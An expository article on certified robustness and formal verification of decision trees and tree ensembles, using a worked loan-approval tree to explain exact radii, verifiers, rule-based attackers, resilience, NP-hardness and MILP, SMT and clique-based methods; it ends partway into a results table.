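# Certified robustness and verification of decision tree models

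## Decision trees and what a certificate says about them

A decision tree is a classifier that applies a series of simple tests, each comparing one attribute of the input, such as an applicant's income, with a fixed threshold. The result of each test determines which test comes next, until the input reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A tree has finitely many leaves, and all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same answer. This makes it possible to prove facts about a tree that could not be established by trying inputs one by one, for example that an error of up to 2 points in any attribute would not have changed a particular decision. Such a proof is called a certificate, and certified robustness is the study of how to compute certificates and how much they guarantee.

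Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, began studying decision trees rather late. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021), they did not study single trees at first because trees were so much easier to verify than neural networks that the problem did not seem interesting. Ensembles, which combine many trees, are harder to verify.

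### From root to leaf

Decision trees still classify an input the way *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) described. Starting at the root, we apply the test at each node and follow the branch that matches the outcome until we reach a leaf, which gives the class. For example, suppose a loan tree uses two attributes, income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The root tests whether income is at most 5. If it is, the tree rejects the application when savings are at most 6 and grants the loan otherwise. If income is above 5, the tree rejects the application only when savings are at most 3.

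On a square plot with income along the bottom and savings up the side, the root test is a vertical line at income 5. To the left of that line, a horizontal line at savings 6 separates rejection below from approval above. To the right, the horizontal line is at savings 3. The rejection region is therefore shaped like two stairs, six units high on the left and three on the right.

| Leaf box | Income | Savings | Answer |
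|---|---|---|---|
| lower left | 0 to 5 | 0 to 6 | reject |
| upper left | 0 to 5 | above 6, up to 10 | grant |
| lower right | above 5, up to 10 | 0 to 3 | reject |
| upper right | above 5, up to 10 | above 3, up to 10 | grant |

A leaf box is the set of inputs that reach a given leaf, described by one interval for each attribute. The four boxes cover the square and do not overlap. An income of exactly 5 passes the test "at most 5" and goes left, so *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines each side of a box as an interval that excludes its lower end and includes its upper end. The same description applies with thirty attributes. An attribute that is not tested on the path to a leaf keeps its full range.

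### Growing a tree

A learning algorithm chooses the tests using examples whose class is already known. The *Decision Trees* chapter of the user guide to scikit-learn, a Python library, explains that practical algorithms are greedy because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete. At each node the algorithm tries the attributes and candidate thresholds, keeps the split that best separates the classes, and repeats the search inside each part. It stops at a preset depth or when a node holds too few examples to divide.

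"Best" requires a measure of how mixed a group is. Let p_k be the share of class k among the examples at a node. The entropy of the node is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

which is 0 when all the examples belong to one class and 1 bit when two classes are equally common. If a split sends n_i of the node's n examples to child i, its information gain is the fall in entropy:

Gain = H(node) − Σ (n_i / n) · H(child i)

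Gini impurity is a common alternative to entropy and takes the place of H in the same formula:

G = Σ p_k (1 − p_k) = 1 − Σ p_k²

It equals the chance that two random draws from the node, with replacement, differ in class.

Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, 9 of them suitable for an unspecified activity and 5 not, with an entropy of 0.940 bits. Splitting them by outlook gives five sunny mornings (2 suitable), four overcast ones (all suitable) and five rainy ones (3 suitable). The sunny and rainy groups each have an entropy of 0.971 bits and the overcast group has zero, so the weighted average is 0.694 and the gain is 0.246 bits. Splitting by humidity would gain 0.151, by wind 0.048 and by temperature 0.029, so the tree splits on outlook at the root. Outlook is also the best split by Gini impurity, which it lowers from 0.459 to 0.343. If the procedure isn't stopped early, it tends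 to produce a tree that fits its training examples too closely. Pruning, the usual remedy, also changes what one can certify.

### Forests and boosted trees

A combination of trees is usually more accurate than any one of them. For a random forest, Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, grew each tree on its own random sample of the examples, drawn with replacement, and chose each node's split from a small random group of attributes. The trees are not pruned. Each casts one vote, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. On a German credit data set of 1,000 cases, the individual trees were wrong 33.3% of the time and the forest 24.4%.

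Boosted trees depend on one another. In the form that Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, use, the prediction is a sum,

ŷ(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

where each f_k is a tree whose leaves hold numbers instead of classes. Training adds the trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce the error that the sum so far still makes. For a yes-or-no question, scikit-learn's *Ensembles* describes the last step: a sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability. A positive sum means a probability above one half, so only the sign matters for the answer. Chen and Guestrin's software became a standard tool quickly; of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015, 17 used it.

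A two-class forest fits the same scheme if each leaf contributes +1 or −1, and Chen and colleagues verify both kinds of ensemble as sums. Ensembles are hard to verify because each tree divides the input space differently. The ensemble's output is fixed only within regions where leaf boxes, one from each tree, overlap, and there can be an enormous number of these regions.

### Why a readable tree can be fragile

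The loan tree is quick to read, but reading it does not show how close a given applicant is to a cut. The tree rejects an applicant with savings of 5 and an income of 5.0, but grants a loan to one with the same savings and an income of 5.1. The extra 0.1 of income changes which savings rule applies, from "above 6" to "above 3". *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) makes the general point that a small change in the root attribute can send the input to an entirely different subtree, which amounts to a different model.

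The growing procedure does not prevent this, because entropy and Gini impurity depend only on how many examples of each class fall on each side of a threshold. A threshold 0.01 points from the nearest applicant scores the same as one 2 points away if both split the applicants the same way.

Moshkovitz and colleagues show that a readable tree cannot always avoid the problem, even when the data leave room between the classes. They call data r-separated when examples of opposite classes lie at least 2r apart, and they construct well-separated data on d attributes for which any tree that beats guessing by a margin γ must have a size of at least γ·2^d. With 20 attributes and a margin of 0.1, the minimum size is about 105,000, far more than a person can read. The construction is extreme, because the class depends on the parity of all the attributes. They also prove that when a weighted sum of the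 attributes separates the classes with a margin, a short table of points, which is a special kind of tree, can be accurate, readable and robust.

### The exact radius

Measuring how fragile a prediction is requires a distance between inputs. Most work on trees uses L-infinity distance, the largest change made to any single attribute. If an applicant's income rises by 2 and savings by 1, the L-infinity distance is 2, the larger of the two changes, not their sum. All inputs within a distance ε of a given input form a square around it, or a cube in more dimensions, which is easy to compare with leaf boxes.

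Write f(x) for the model's answer on input x. The minimal change that alters the prediction has size

r* = min ‖δ‖∞ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

and r* is the exact radius. A certified radius is any distance within which someone has proved that no change alters the prediction, so it can equal r* but never exceed it.

The tree rejects an applicant with income 3 and savings 2. The applicant could get a loan by raising savings above 6, a change of just over 4, or by raising income above 5 and savings above 3. The second option requires changes of just over 2 and just over 1, so its L-infinity distance is just over 2. No other leaf box grants loans, so the exact radius is 2. At a distance of exactly 2, income can reach 5, which still counts as "at most 5", so the tree still rejects the applicant. A certificate for radius 1.5 would also be true, but weaker. For a single tree, a short algorithm finds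 the exact radius by comparing the input with the leaf boxes.

### Attacks and verifiers

An attack searches for changed inputs that flip the answer. Suppose an attack on this applicant only increases savings. It finds a flip at a distance just above 4, which proves that the exact radius is at most 4. It finds no nearer flip, but that doesn't prove none exists. The nearest flip is at half the distance, and the attack misses it because it never changes income and savings together. More thorough attacks miss less, but as long as they sample possible changes instead of covering them all, they give only an upper bound on r*.

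A verifier has to account for every input in the square. An exact verifier returns r*, while one that approximates to save time returns a lower bound on r*, a distance within which it has ruled out every flip.

Chen and colleagues measured all three quantities on boosted trees, with attributes scaled to run from 0 to 1 and results averaged over 500 test inputs. On a breast-cancer data set, the three averages were close: the attack flipped predictions at a distance of 0.221, the exact radius was 0.210, and their fast verifier guaranteed a radius of 0.208. On a data set of spam web pages, the attack distance was 0.027, the exact radius 0.00076 and the guaranteed radius 0.0005, so using the attack distance as a measure of safety would have overstated the exact radius by a factor of about 35.

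A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that fails, and complete if it certifies every property that holds. The fast verifier is sound, but when it stops early it is incomplete. For an input with an exact radius of 0.00076 and a computed bound of 0.0005, it could not certify a radius of 0.0006, although the claim is true. Urban and Miné call such a result a false alarm. People must check false alarms by other means, but an unsound verifier is worse because its certificates can be false.

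Even a sound method usually depends on assumptions. Urban and Miné point out that many proofs treat inputs as real numbers, while computers round them. scikit-learn stores tree inputs as 32-bit numbers, so an income of 5.00000001 becomes 5 and falls in the left half of the loan tree. In a proof about real numbers, it would fall in the right half.

For a whole test set, the usual summary is verified accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the verifier certifies at a given radius. Suppose a bank tests the loan tree on four applicants:

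| Income | Savings | Tree's answer | Correct? | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | reject | yes | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | grant | yes | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | grant | yes | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | grant | no | 1 |

Ordinary accuracy is 75%. With a complete verifier, verified accuracy is also 75% at radius 0.5, but it drops to 50% at radius 1.5 because the second applicant's prediction is no longer robust. The fourth applicant never counts because the model misclassifies them even without any perturbation. An incomplete verifier can give a lower figure but never a higher one. For comparison, Chen and colleagues reached a verified accuracy of 78% at radius 0.2 on images of handwritten digits, using a large boosted ensemble trained for robustness.

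### One prediction, a whole model, a training procedure

The method of Chen and colleagues can certify a single prediction over any box, not just a square around the input, so one attribute can vary over its full range while the others stay fixed. For the applicant with savings of 2, this shows that the tree rejects at every income from 0 to 10, so income does not affect the decision.

A certificate for a whole model covers every possible input. For the loan tree, one can prove that savings above 6 always bring approval, and that the tree is monotonic, meaning that a rise in income or savings never turns an approval into a rejection. For ensembles, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, check whether all outputs stay within a plausible range. They go through the combinations of paths, one path per tree, and compute the exact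 set of inputs that follows each combination. With B trees of depth d there are 2^(d·B) combinations, about a billion for ten trees of depth 3, though many drop out because no input can follow all the paths at once.

Robustness is harder to require of a whole model than of a single prediction, because any tree that gives both answers has a border between them, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university that admits students above a cut-off grade, where nearly identical students must sometimes get different results. The paper reports 258 violations of robustness around 2,200 test points of a boosted classifier. In 35 cases the nearby training examples had different labels, so a border was expected there. In 137 cases the nearby examples all had the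 same label, and in the remaining 86 there were too few to compare.

Chandra and colleagues propose looking instead for glitches, places where the answer flips and then flips back as one attribute increases. In a breast-cancer model, they found a tiny range where the predicted likelihood of malignancy fell sharply and then rose again as a measure of cell deformity increased. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. A monotone model cannot have glitches, so the loan tree has none, even though it fails the robustness test all along its border.

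All these certificates apply only to the model that was checked. If the bank retrains on next month's applicants, they no longer hold, and scikit-learn's documentation warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. A guarantee about the training procedure covers any model it produces. For example, scikit-learn's boosted-tree learner accepts monotonic constraints, so a bank can require in advance that a higher credit score, all else being equal, never lowers the probability of approval. Another question is whether a prediction would stay the same if the training examples changed.

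When Urban and Miné surveyed the field, most methods applied to finished models and few to training or data preparation. They considered the software that cleans and prepares data the most fragile part of the process. If that software had recorded savings in the wrong currency, the bank would turn down the wrong people even though every certificate for the resulting loan tree would be correct, because the certificates cover only the tree.

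## Computing the exact radius for a single tree

The exact radius of a tree's prediction is the distance from the input to the nearest leaf box with a different label. Chen and colleagues compute it in time proportional to the size of the tree.

### Boxes and distances

The algorithm works out the boxes from the root down. The root's box is the whole input space. Suppose a node tests whether attribute t is at most η, and the node's own box allows that attribute the interval (l, r], which excludes l and includes r. For attribute t, the children get

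left child: (l, min(r, η)]

right child: (max(l, η), r]

and they inherit every other interval unchanged. In the loan tree, the root test gives its right child incomes in (5, 10], and the savings test below it then gives the upper right leaf savings in (3, 10]. The min and max matter when a path tests the same attribute twice. After "income at most 5", a later test of "income at most 8" leaves the left child's upper limit at 5, and no input can reach the right child.

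Given an input x and a leaf box, the change that attribute t needs is

ε_t = 0 if l_t < x_t ≤ r_t

ε_t = x_t − r_t if x_t > r_t

ε_t = l_t − x_t if x_t ≤ l_t

The L-infinity distance to the box is the largest ε_t, and the exact radius is

r* = min over leaves with another label of (max over t of ε_t)

### Two applicants close to a cut

Applicant A has an income of 3 and savings of 5.9. Applicant B has an income of 4.9 and savings of 1. The tree rejects both, and each is 0.1 away from the nearest threshold on the path to its leaf. Only two boxes grant loans:

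| Granting box | A: change in income, savings | A: distance | B: change in income, savings | B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper left | 0, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| upper right | 2, 0 | 2 | 0.1, 2 | 2 |

A's exact radius is 0.1 and B's is 2. B is close to the root's threshold, but at savings of 1 the tree rejects on both sides of it, so crossing it doesn't change the prediction unless savings also rise above 3. A cruder check that measured only the distance to the nearest threshold would certify 0.1 for both applicants, which is sound but 20 times too small for B.

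A change of exactly r* leaves A and B rejected, but it can flip other answers. For example, the tree grants a loan to an applicant with income 6 and savings 5, whose radius is 1, and lowering the income by exactly 1 flips that answer. It is therefore safest to read a certificate as covering every distance below r*, but not r* itself.

### What the computation costs

With n nodes and d attributes, the method handles d intervals per box and takes O(nd) time. A tree with 256 leaves has 511 nodes, so with 51 attributes there are about 26,000 intervals, which a computer can process very quickly. Because the boxes do not depend on the applicant, they can be computed once and reused for every input, as *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes. The paper gives the same O(nd) time for any L_p norm, a family of distances that includes the sum of all the changes.

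The choice of distance can change which box is nearest. An applicant with income 1 and savings 1 needs 5 more in savings to reach the upper left box, or 4 more in income and 2 more in savings to reach the upper right. The upper right box is nearer if distance is the largest single change (4 versus 5), but the upper left is nearer if distance is the sum of the changes (5 versus 6).

For L-infinity distance, Chen and colleagues also give an O(n) version, which doesn't store a separate box for each leaf. It walks through the tree carrying one number p, the largest change needed so far. Each test narrows a single interval, so only that attribute's distance can grow, and p becomes the larger of its old value and the new distance. For B, p stays at 0 on the left of the root and rises to 5 at the upper left leaf. On the right of the root it starts at 0.1 and rises to 2 at the upper right leaf, and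 the smaller result is the radius. (The pseudocode in the paper starts the running minimum at 0, which must be a slip, since it could then never rise. It has to start at infinity.)

Often one only needs to know whether a prediction can change within a fixed radius, as when computing verified accuracy. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) points out that this can be much easier than finding the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The difference hardly matters for a single tree but matters more for an ensemble.

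### Attackers who follow rules

A distance treats all changes of the same size alike. This is plausible for image pixels, but Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020) argue in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* that it suits decisions such as loans badly. Their example is a married customer who claims to be unmarried because the model favours unmarried people. They describe an attacker by a budget and a set of rewriting rules. Each rule names an attribute, the range of values in which it applies, the amounts it can add, and a cost. The attacker can use the rules in any order, and repeatedly, until the budget runs out.

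Suppose that loan applicants can overstate their income in steps of up to 0.5, each at a cost of 5, and their savings in steps of up to 1, each at a cost of 4, whatever values they start from. A gets a loan with one savings step, at a cost of 4. B's cheapest route is one income step and three savings steps, at a cost of 17, because two savings steps would raise B's savings only to 3, which the tree still rejects. The earlier applicant with income 3 and savings 2 has the same exact radius as B but would need five savings steps, at a cost of 20.

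Calzavara and colleagues built TreeCert, which certifies a tree against such an attacker. It translates the tree into a program of nested if-statements and the attacker into a second program, which is a loop. Each pass of the loop picks a rule at random, checks that the rule applies and that the budget covers its cost, changes the attribute by a random permitted amount, and subtracts the cost from the budget. The loop may stop at any point. Every possible attack is one run of the attacker's program, but there are infinitely many runs.

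Abstract interpretation, a standard technique for proving facts about programs, gets around this by running the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. A very simple description keeps only the sign of a number. A positive plus a positive is then positive, while a positive plus a negative could be anything. TreeCert's descriptions are systems of linear inequalities. If u counts the uses of the income rule and v the uses of the savings rule, a budget of 10 gives

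income ≤ new income ≤ income + 0.5u

savings ≤ new savings ≤ savings + v

5u + 4v ≤ 10, with u, v ≥ 0

TreeCert derives the inequalities once for each attacker. For each test input, it then substitutes the input's values and finds the leaves that remain reachable. If all of these leaves have the correct label, TreeCert certifies the input.

The method is sound because the inequalities cover every real attack, but they may also admit attacks that cannot happen. For example, they don't require u and v to be whole numbers. For B, an income above 5 then needs u just over 0.2, and savings above 3 need v just over 2, at a total cost just over 9. An analysis that used only these inequalities would raise a false alarm for B at a budget of 10, although the cheapest real attack costs 17.

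In practice there were few false alarms. Calzavara and colleagues trained trees on three public data sets and compared TreeCert with an older exhaustive method, which enumerates enough attacks to find every flip. The census attacker could, for example, raise a capital gain by $200 at a cost of 5, or an age by one year at a cost of 10. At the largest budgets they compared, the error rates were:

| Data set | Budget | No attack | True rate under attack | TreeCert's upper bound |
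|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 80 | 14% | 20% | 21% |
| House prices | 40 | 10% | 18% | 19% |
| Wine quality | 60 | 24% | 38% | 40% |

On the census data TreeCert always finished within an hour, while the exhaustive method needed more than 12 hours once the budget reached 100.

Some of TreeCert's remaining false alarms arose because it tracked how far a rule could move an attribute, but not whether the attribute had started in the range where the rule applies. *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2022) presents TreeCert's successor, ML-Cert, which splits the analysis into cases according to which attributes the attacker can change. In the main decision-tree experiments, ML-Cert raised nine false alarms across all data sets and budgets. For house prices at a budget of 40, it took about 6 minutes, while the exhaustive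 method took almost 4 hours.

The researchers set the rules themselves after looking at the data, and they say that domain experts would need to define the threats in real use. The certificate covers only attacks that the rules allow, so it does not apply if an applicant can forge a payslip more cheaply than the bank assumed.

### Applicants outside the test set

Verified accuracy is measured on the test inputs, but the bank will be deciding about other people, and a better model of the attacker does not fix this. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small tree and ten test points. Shifting the points slightly leaves accuracy at 0.9, but the share of points that are both correctly classified and safe from attack falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

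A model is stable on an input if no permitted attack changes its prediction, and robust if that prediction is also correct. Resilience is a stricter measure that requires the model to be robust on the test input and stable on every input in a neighbourhood around it, such as all inputs within L-infinity distance ε.

Suppose that rejecting B is correct and that an attacker can change each attribute by up to 1.5. If neighbours are up to 0.3 away, an attack on a neighbour ends at most 1.8 from B, which is inside the exact radius of 2, so the tree is resilient on B. If neighbours are up to 0.6 away, the tree is not resilient on B, because an attack can end 2.1 from B. When the attack and the neighbourhood are both L-infinity distances, resilience is the same as robustness at the sum of the two distances, so the exact radius is enough to decide it. The definition of resilience adds more when the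 attacker's changes are limited in a different way from the neighbourhood, for example to a single attribute.

To check resilience, Calzavara and colleagues map the unstable parts of the input space from the tree alone, without test data. Their algorithm passes records down the tree. Each record contains the region where a group of inputs started, the region where an attack may have moved them, and the cost of that attack. At the leaves, the algorithm looks for inputs that get one label without an attack but can get a different one under attack.

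If an attacker can change one attribute of the loan tree by up to 1, the unstable inputs form three strips:

- savings between 5 and 7, for incomes up to 5
- savings between 2 and 4, for incomes above 5
- incomes between 4 and 6, for savings between 3 and 6

Counting overlaps once, the strips cover 24% of the square. A lies in the first strip. B lies in none, because the part of the root's cut where both sides reject has no strip. A bank could use such a map to send applicants in the strips to a loan officer, so that no permitted attack could turn one automatic answer into the opposite one.

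The researchers proved that the map flags every unstable input, and they conjecture that for a single tree it flags no stable ones. In their experiments, the robustness figures computed from the map matched the exact ones for all single-tree models. On a diabetes data set, the analysis took less than a second for trees up to depth 15, but early trials on handwritten digits, with 784 attributes, suggested that it may not scale to such data.

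The 2022 journal version of *Beyond Robustness* reports results on four data sets, with an attacker who can change one attribute. The table gives the figures for ordinary trees of depth 5. For the last column, the researchers randomly moved each test point within its neighbourhood 100 times and kept the worst outcome.

| Data set | Accuracy | Robust | Resilient (lower bound) | Robust after the worst moves |
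|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.721 | 0.636 | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.330 | 0.334 |
| Breast cancer | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| Sensorless | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.399 | 0.401 |

A resilient point survives any such move, so the last column is an upper bound on resilience, and the true value lies between the last two columns. Those two columns differ by at most 0.004, so the low figures don't come from an overly conservative analysis.

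The Sensorless tree classifies every test point correctly and is robust on 93% of them against a change of 0.20 in one attribute, where attributes run from 0 to 1. Yet for more than half of the test points, a shift of at most 0.03 in each attribute is enough to remove that robustness, so those points must lie just beyond the attacker's reach. A list of the exact radii would have shown much of this, but the share of points certified at a single radius does not.

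Resilience still depends on the test set, though less heavily. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses no test set. A model's thresholds divide the input space into finitely many regions, and the paper counts those in which changing chosen attributes, such as race or age, can change the output by more than a set margin. The loan tree has one income threshold and two savings thresholds, which make six regions. Changing income alone can flip the answer in two of them, where savings are between 3 and 6. These two regions are a third of the total and cover 30% of the square, but neither figure measures the share of the bank's applicants with savings in that range.

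## Verifying random forests and boosted trees

One pass over the leaf boxes gives the exact radius for a single tree. The trees in an ensemble all take the same input, so the leaf an applicant reaches in one tree limits the leaves they can reach in the others. A check that ignores these limits is still sound, but it can fail to certify a radius that holds.

### Why results for single trees do not add up

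Suppose an ensemble has two trees that test a single attribute, x. The first scores +1 when x is above 5.5 and −2 otherwise. The second scores +1 when x is at most 4.5 and −2 otherwise. The ensemble predicts yes if the sum of their scores is positive. At x = 5 both trees score −2, so the sum is −4 and the prediction is no.

Now let x change by up to 1, so that it can take any value from 4 to 6. Each tree can reach +1 somewhere in this range, and adding the two best scores gives +2, which would flip the answer. But the two trees need different values of x to reach their best scores:

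| Value of x | First tree | Second tree | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 4.5 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| above 4.5, up to 5.5 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| above 5.5, up to 6 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The true maximum is −1, so the prediction is robust. The sum is negative for every x, so no change to x can flip the prediction, even though a change slightly larger than 0.5 can alter either tree's score.

An ensemble's score can never exceed the sum of its trees' maximum scores, so if that sum is negative, the prediction is safe. If the sum is positive, the bound doesn't show whether the prediction is safe. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* proves that such bounds are sound and uses them as a quick first test that visits each leaf only once.

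For some ensembles the quick test is exact. In the loan tree, raising income or savings never lowers the score. If every tree in an ensemble has this property, they all reach their highest score at the same point, the corner of the square where both attributes have risen as far as allowed. To check a rejected applicant with income 3 and savings 2 against changes of up to 1.5, a bank needs to run the ensemble only once, on income 4.5 and savings 3.5. The difficulty arises when the same change raises one tree's score and lowers another's, as with the two trees on x. Boosting can easily produce such trees, because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

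### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that deciding whether an ensemble gives a positive score to at least one input is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would lead to fast algorithms for all of them.

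The proof starts from a member of this family called 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A clause looks like "a or not b or c". Kantchelian and colleagues give each variable an attribute, with values above 0.5 meaning true, and turn each clause into a tree with three levels of tests. The clause is false on only one path through its tree. The leaf at the end of that path has a score equal to the negative of the number of clauses, and every other leaf has a score of +1.

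With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies all of them scores 13. If any clause fails, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive score exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied at once, so a fast verifier for all ensembles would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The trees in this construction are tiny, so the hardness comes from their number and the attributes they share.

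Checking robustness in L-infinity distance is easy if every tree has only one test. Trees that test different attributes cannot conflict, so one can treat each attribute separately, adding up its trees' scores between each pair of neighbouring thresholds and keeping the best total.

In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study a broader question, called sensitivity: whether changing a chosen attribute, such as race, could flip the answer for any possible applicant. They prove that answering it is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) even when each tree has only one test. Their proof uses the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a target.

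Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Each number gets a yes-or-no attribute and a tree that adds the number to the score if the attribute is yes. One more tree adds −11.5 or −10.5, depending on the applicant's race. Changing race alone can flip the sign of the score only if the other trees add up to exactly 11, as they do when only the attributes for 3 and 8 are yes. With a long list of large numbers, finding such an applicant is as hard as solving the original puzzle. A robustness check avoids this search because it starts from a known applicant.

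These results concern the worst case. An ensemble trained on real data may be far easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle.

### Handing the problem to a general solver

Kantchelian and colleagues translate the search for the nearest flip into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). This is a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and good commercial solvers exist for it. The loan tree shows how the translation works. Each test gets a variable that is 1 if the test holds and 0 if it fails:

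p₀: income ≤ 5  p₁: savings ≤ 6  p₂: savings ≤ 3

Savings of at most 3 are also at most 6, so the program needs the constraint p₂ ≤ p₁. Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 for the leaf that the input reaches. With l₁ for lower left, l₂ for upper left, l₃ for lower right and l₄ for upper right, the constraints are

l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1

l₁ + l₂ = p₀

l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂

l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄

The last line, for example, rules out the lower right leaf unless savings are at most 3. If rejection scores −1 and approval +1, a rejected applicant's answer flips when

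−l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + l₄ ≥ 0

The distance depends on the applicant. With income 3 and savings 2, moving income above 5 takes a change of 2. Moving savings above 3 takes a change of 1, and moving them above 6 takes 3 more. The program therefore minimises a number b subject to

2(1 − p₀) ≤ b

(1 − p₂) + 3(1 − p₁) ≤ b

The best solution sets p₀ = 0, p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, which selects the upper right leaf and gives b = 2, the exact radius. In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, trees with the same test share one variable for it, and the flip condition sums the scores of all the trees. In the two-tree example, the constraint linking "x ≤ 4.5" to "x ≤ 5.5" prevents the trees from both scoring +1.

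The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially. Solvers first allow the variables to be fractions, which makes the problem easy, and then fix them one by one to 0 or 1, discarding branches that cannot improve on the best solution so far. For the loan tree, the fractional version gives b = 0.75, a valid but poor lower bound on the radius. It sends half of the applicant to the lower left leaf, three eighths to the upper right and one eighth to the upper left. Chen and colleagues tested the fractional version alone on nine data sets. For ordinary boosted trees, it gave radii between about an eighth and a third of the exact ones and took at least 40% as long as the full computation. For ensembles trained for robustness, the radius fell as low as a twenty-seventh of the exact one.

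Kantchelian and colleagues used the exact method to compare models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees misclassified only 0.25% of the test images and a forest of 80 trees only 0.20%, yet smaller changes were enough to fool these two than any other model tested, including a neural network and linear classifiers. The researchers then trained a hardened ensemble on more than 11 million images with up to 28 of the 784 pixels altered. The solver was still running on this model after a day.

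They therefore reported the smallest changes they found within an hour that flipped the model's answer. For the hardened model, these changes altered more pixels than those for any other model they tested, but nobody has proved that no smaller attack exists. Under the other three distances, including L-infinity, the changes they found were smaller than the exact minimums for the original ensemble, so hardening the model against one kind of change had made it more fragile to the others.

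Other researchers use an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula with arithmetic true. In this encoding each tree becomes a nested condition:

score = if income ≤ 5 then (if savings ≤ 6 then −1 else +1) else (if savings ≤ 3 then −1 else +1)

To certify a radius of 1.5 for the same applicant, the solver searches for an income from 1.5 to 4.5 and savings from 0.5 to 3.5 that make the score positive. It finds that no such values exist, which proves that the radius is safe. At radius 3, it could return an income of 5.5 and savings of 4 as a counterexample. Each query tests whether a single radius is safe, so finding the exact radius takes a series of queries.

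The SMT encoding is flexible. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses it to check models of earthquake damage against physical requirements from experts. It is less attractive for verifying robustness, because SMT solvers tend to be slower than MILP solvers, sometimes much slower, according to *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024).

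### Overlapping boxes as a graph

Unlike general solvers, Chen and colleagues' method exploits the fact that leaves are boxes. It builds a graph with a node for each leaf that the permitted changes can reach, and links two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. The graph for the two-tree example has four nodes, with every pair of leaves from different trees linked except the two leaves that score +1. The highest total among the linked pairs is −1.

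With more trees, an input picks out one leaf from each, and these leaves all overlap because they all contain that input. They form a clique, a group of dots in which every two are linked. The method also requires every clique with one leaf per tree to correspond to a real input. This fails for many shapes. For example, three discs can overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point.

If every pair of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share at least one input. Suppose three leaves allow incomes of 0 to 5, 4 to 8 and 3 to 6. The largest lower end is 4 and the smallest upper end is 5. Because the intervals with these ends overlap, the lower end must be below the upper one, and every interval contains the incomes between them. The same reasoning works for any number of intervals and for each attribute separately. Combining one such value per attribute gives an input that lies in all the boxes.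 Under L-infinity distance, the set of permitted changes is also a box, so the argument covers it too.

Verification then means finding the clique with the highest total score. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d attributes, Chen and colleagues show that the time grows no faster than

min(n^K, (2Kn)^d)

The first term counts the ways to pick one leaf per tree. The second arises because Kn boxes have at most 2Kn ends along each attribute, and these ends cut the input space into a limited number of cells. For 20 trees with 8 leaves each, the first term is about 10^18. With only two attributes, as in the loan example, the second is 320² = 102,400, so exact verification is quick. With eight or more attributes, the second term is larger than the first, so both are at least about 10^18.

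The algorithm merges trees one at a time. It lists all overlapping pairs of leaves from the first two trees, along with each pair's common box and total score. Because the overlap of two boxes is also a box, the algorithm can treat the list as the leaves of a single larger tree and merge that tree with the third, and so on. For a large ensemble, the list becomes far too long to be practical.

The multi-level version avoids the long list by merging only small groups of trees, usually two to four at a time. It then adds up the best score of each group. This total is an upper bound on the ensemble's score, and it is tighter than the sum over single trees because it accounts for the conflicts inside each group. Merging the groups tightens the bound further, until a single group remains and the bound is exact. Stopping at any level still gives a sound bound. In the two-tree example, the bound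 is +2 before merging and −1 after.

Chen and colleagues also describe an improvement that requires little computation and accounts for overlaps between neighbouring trees in a sequence. It detects the conflict in the two-tree example, but would miss it if a third tree that tested only savings stood between the two. Any savings leaf overlaps with both +1 leaves, so the calculation could pass from one +1 leaf to the other even though no input can reach both.

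To turn a bound on the score into a radius, the method tries ten radii in a binary search. The table shows results from 2019 for ordinary boosted trees, with times per input:

| Data set | Trees | Guaranteed radius ÷ exact radius | MILP solver | Multi-level method | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
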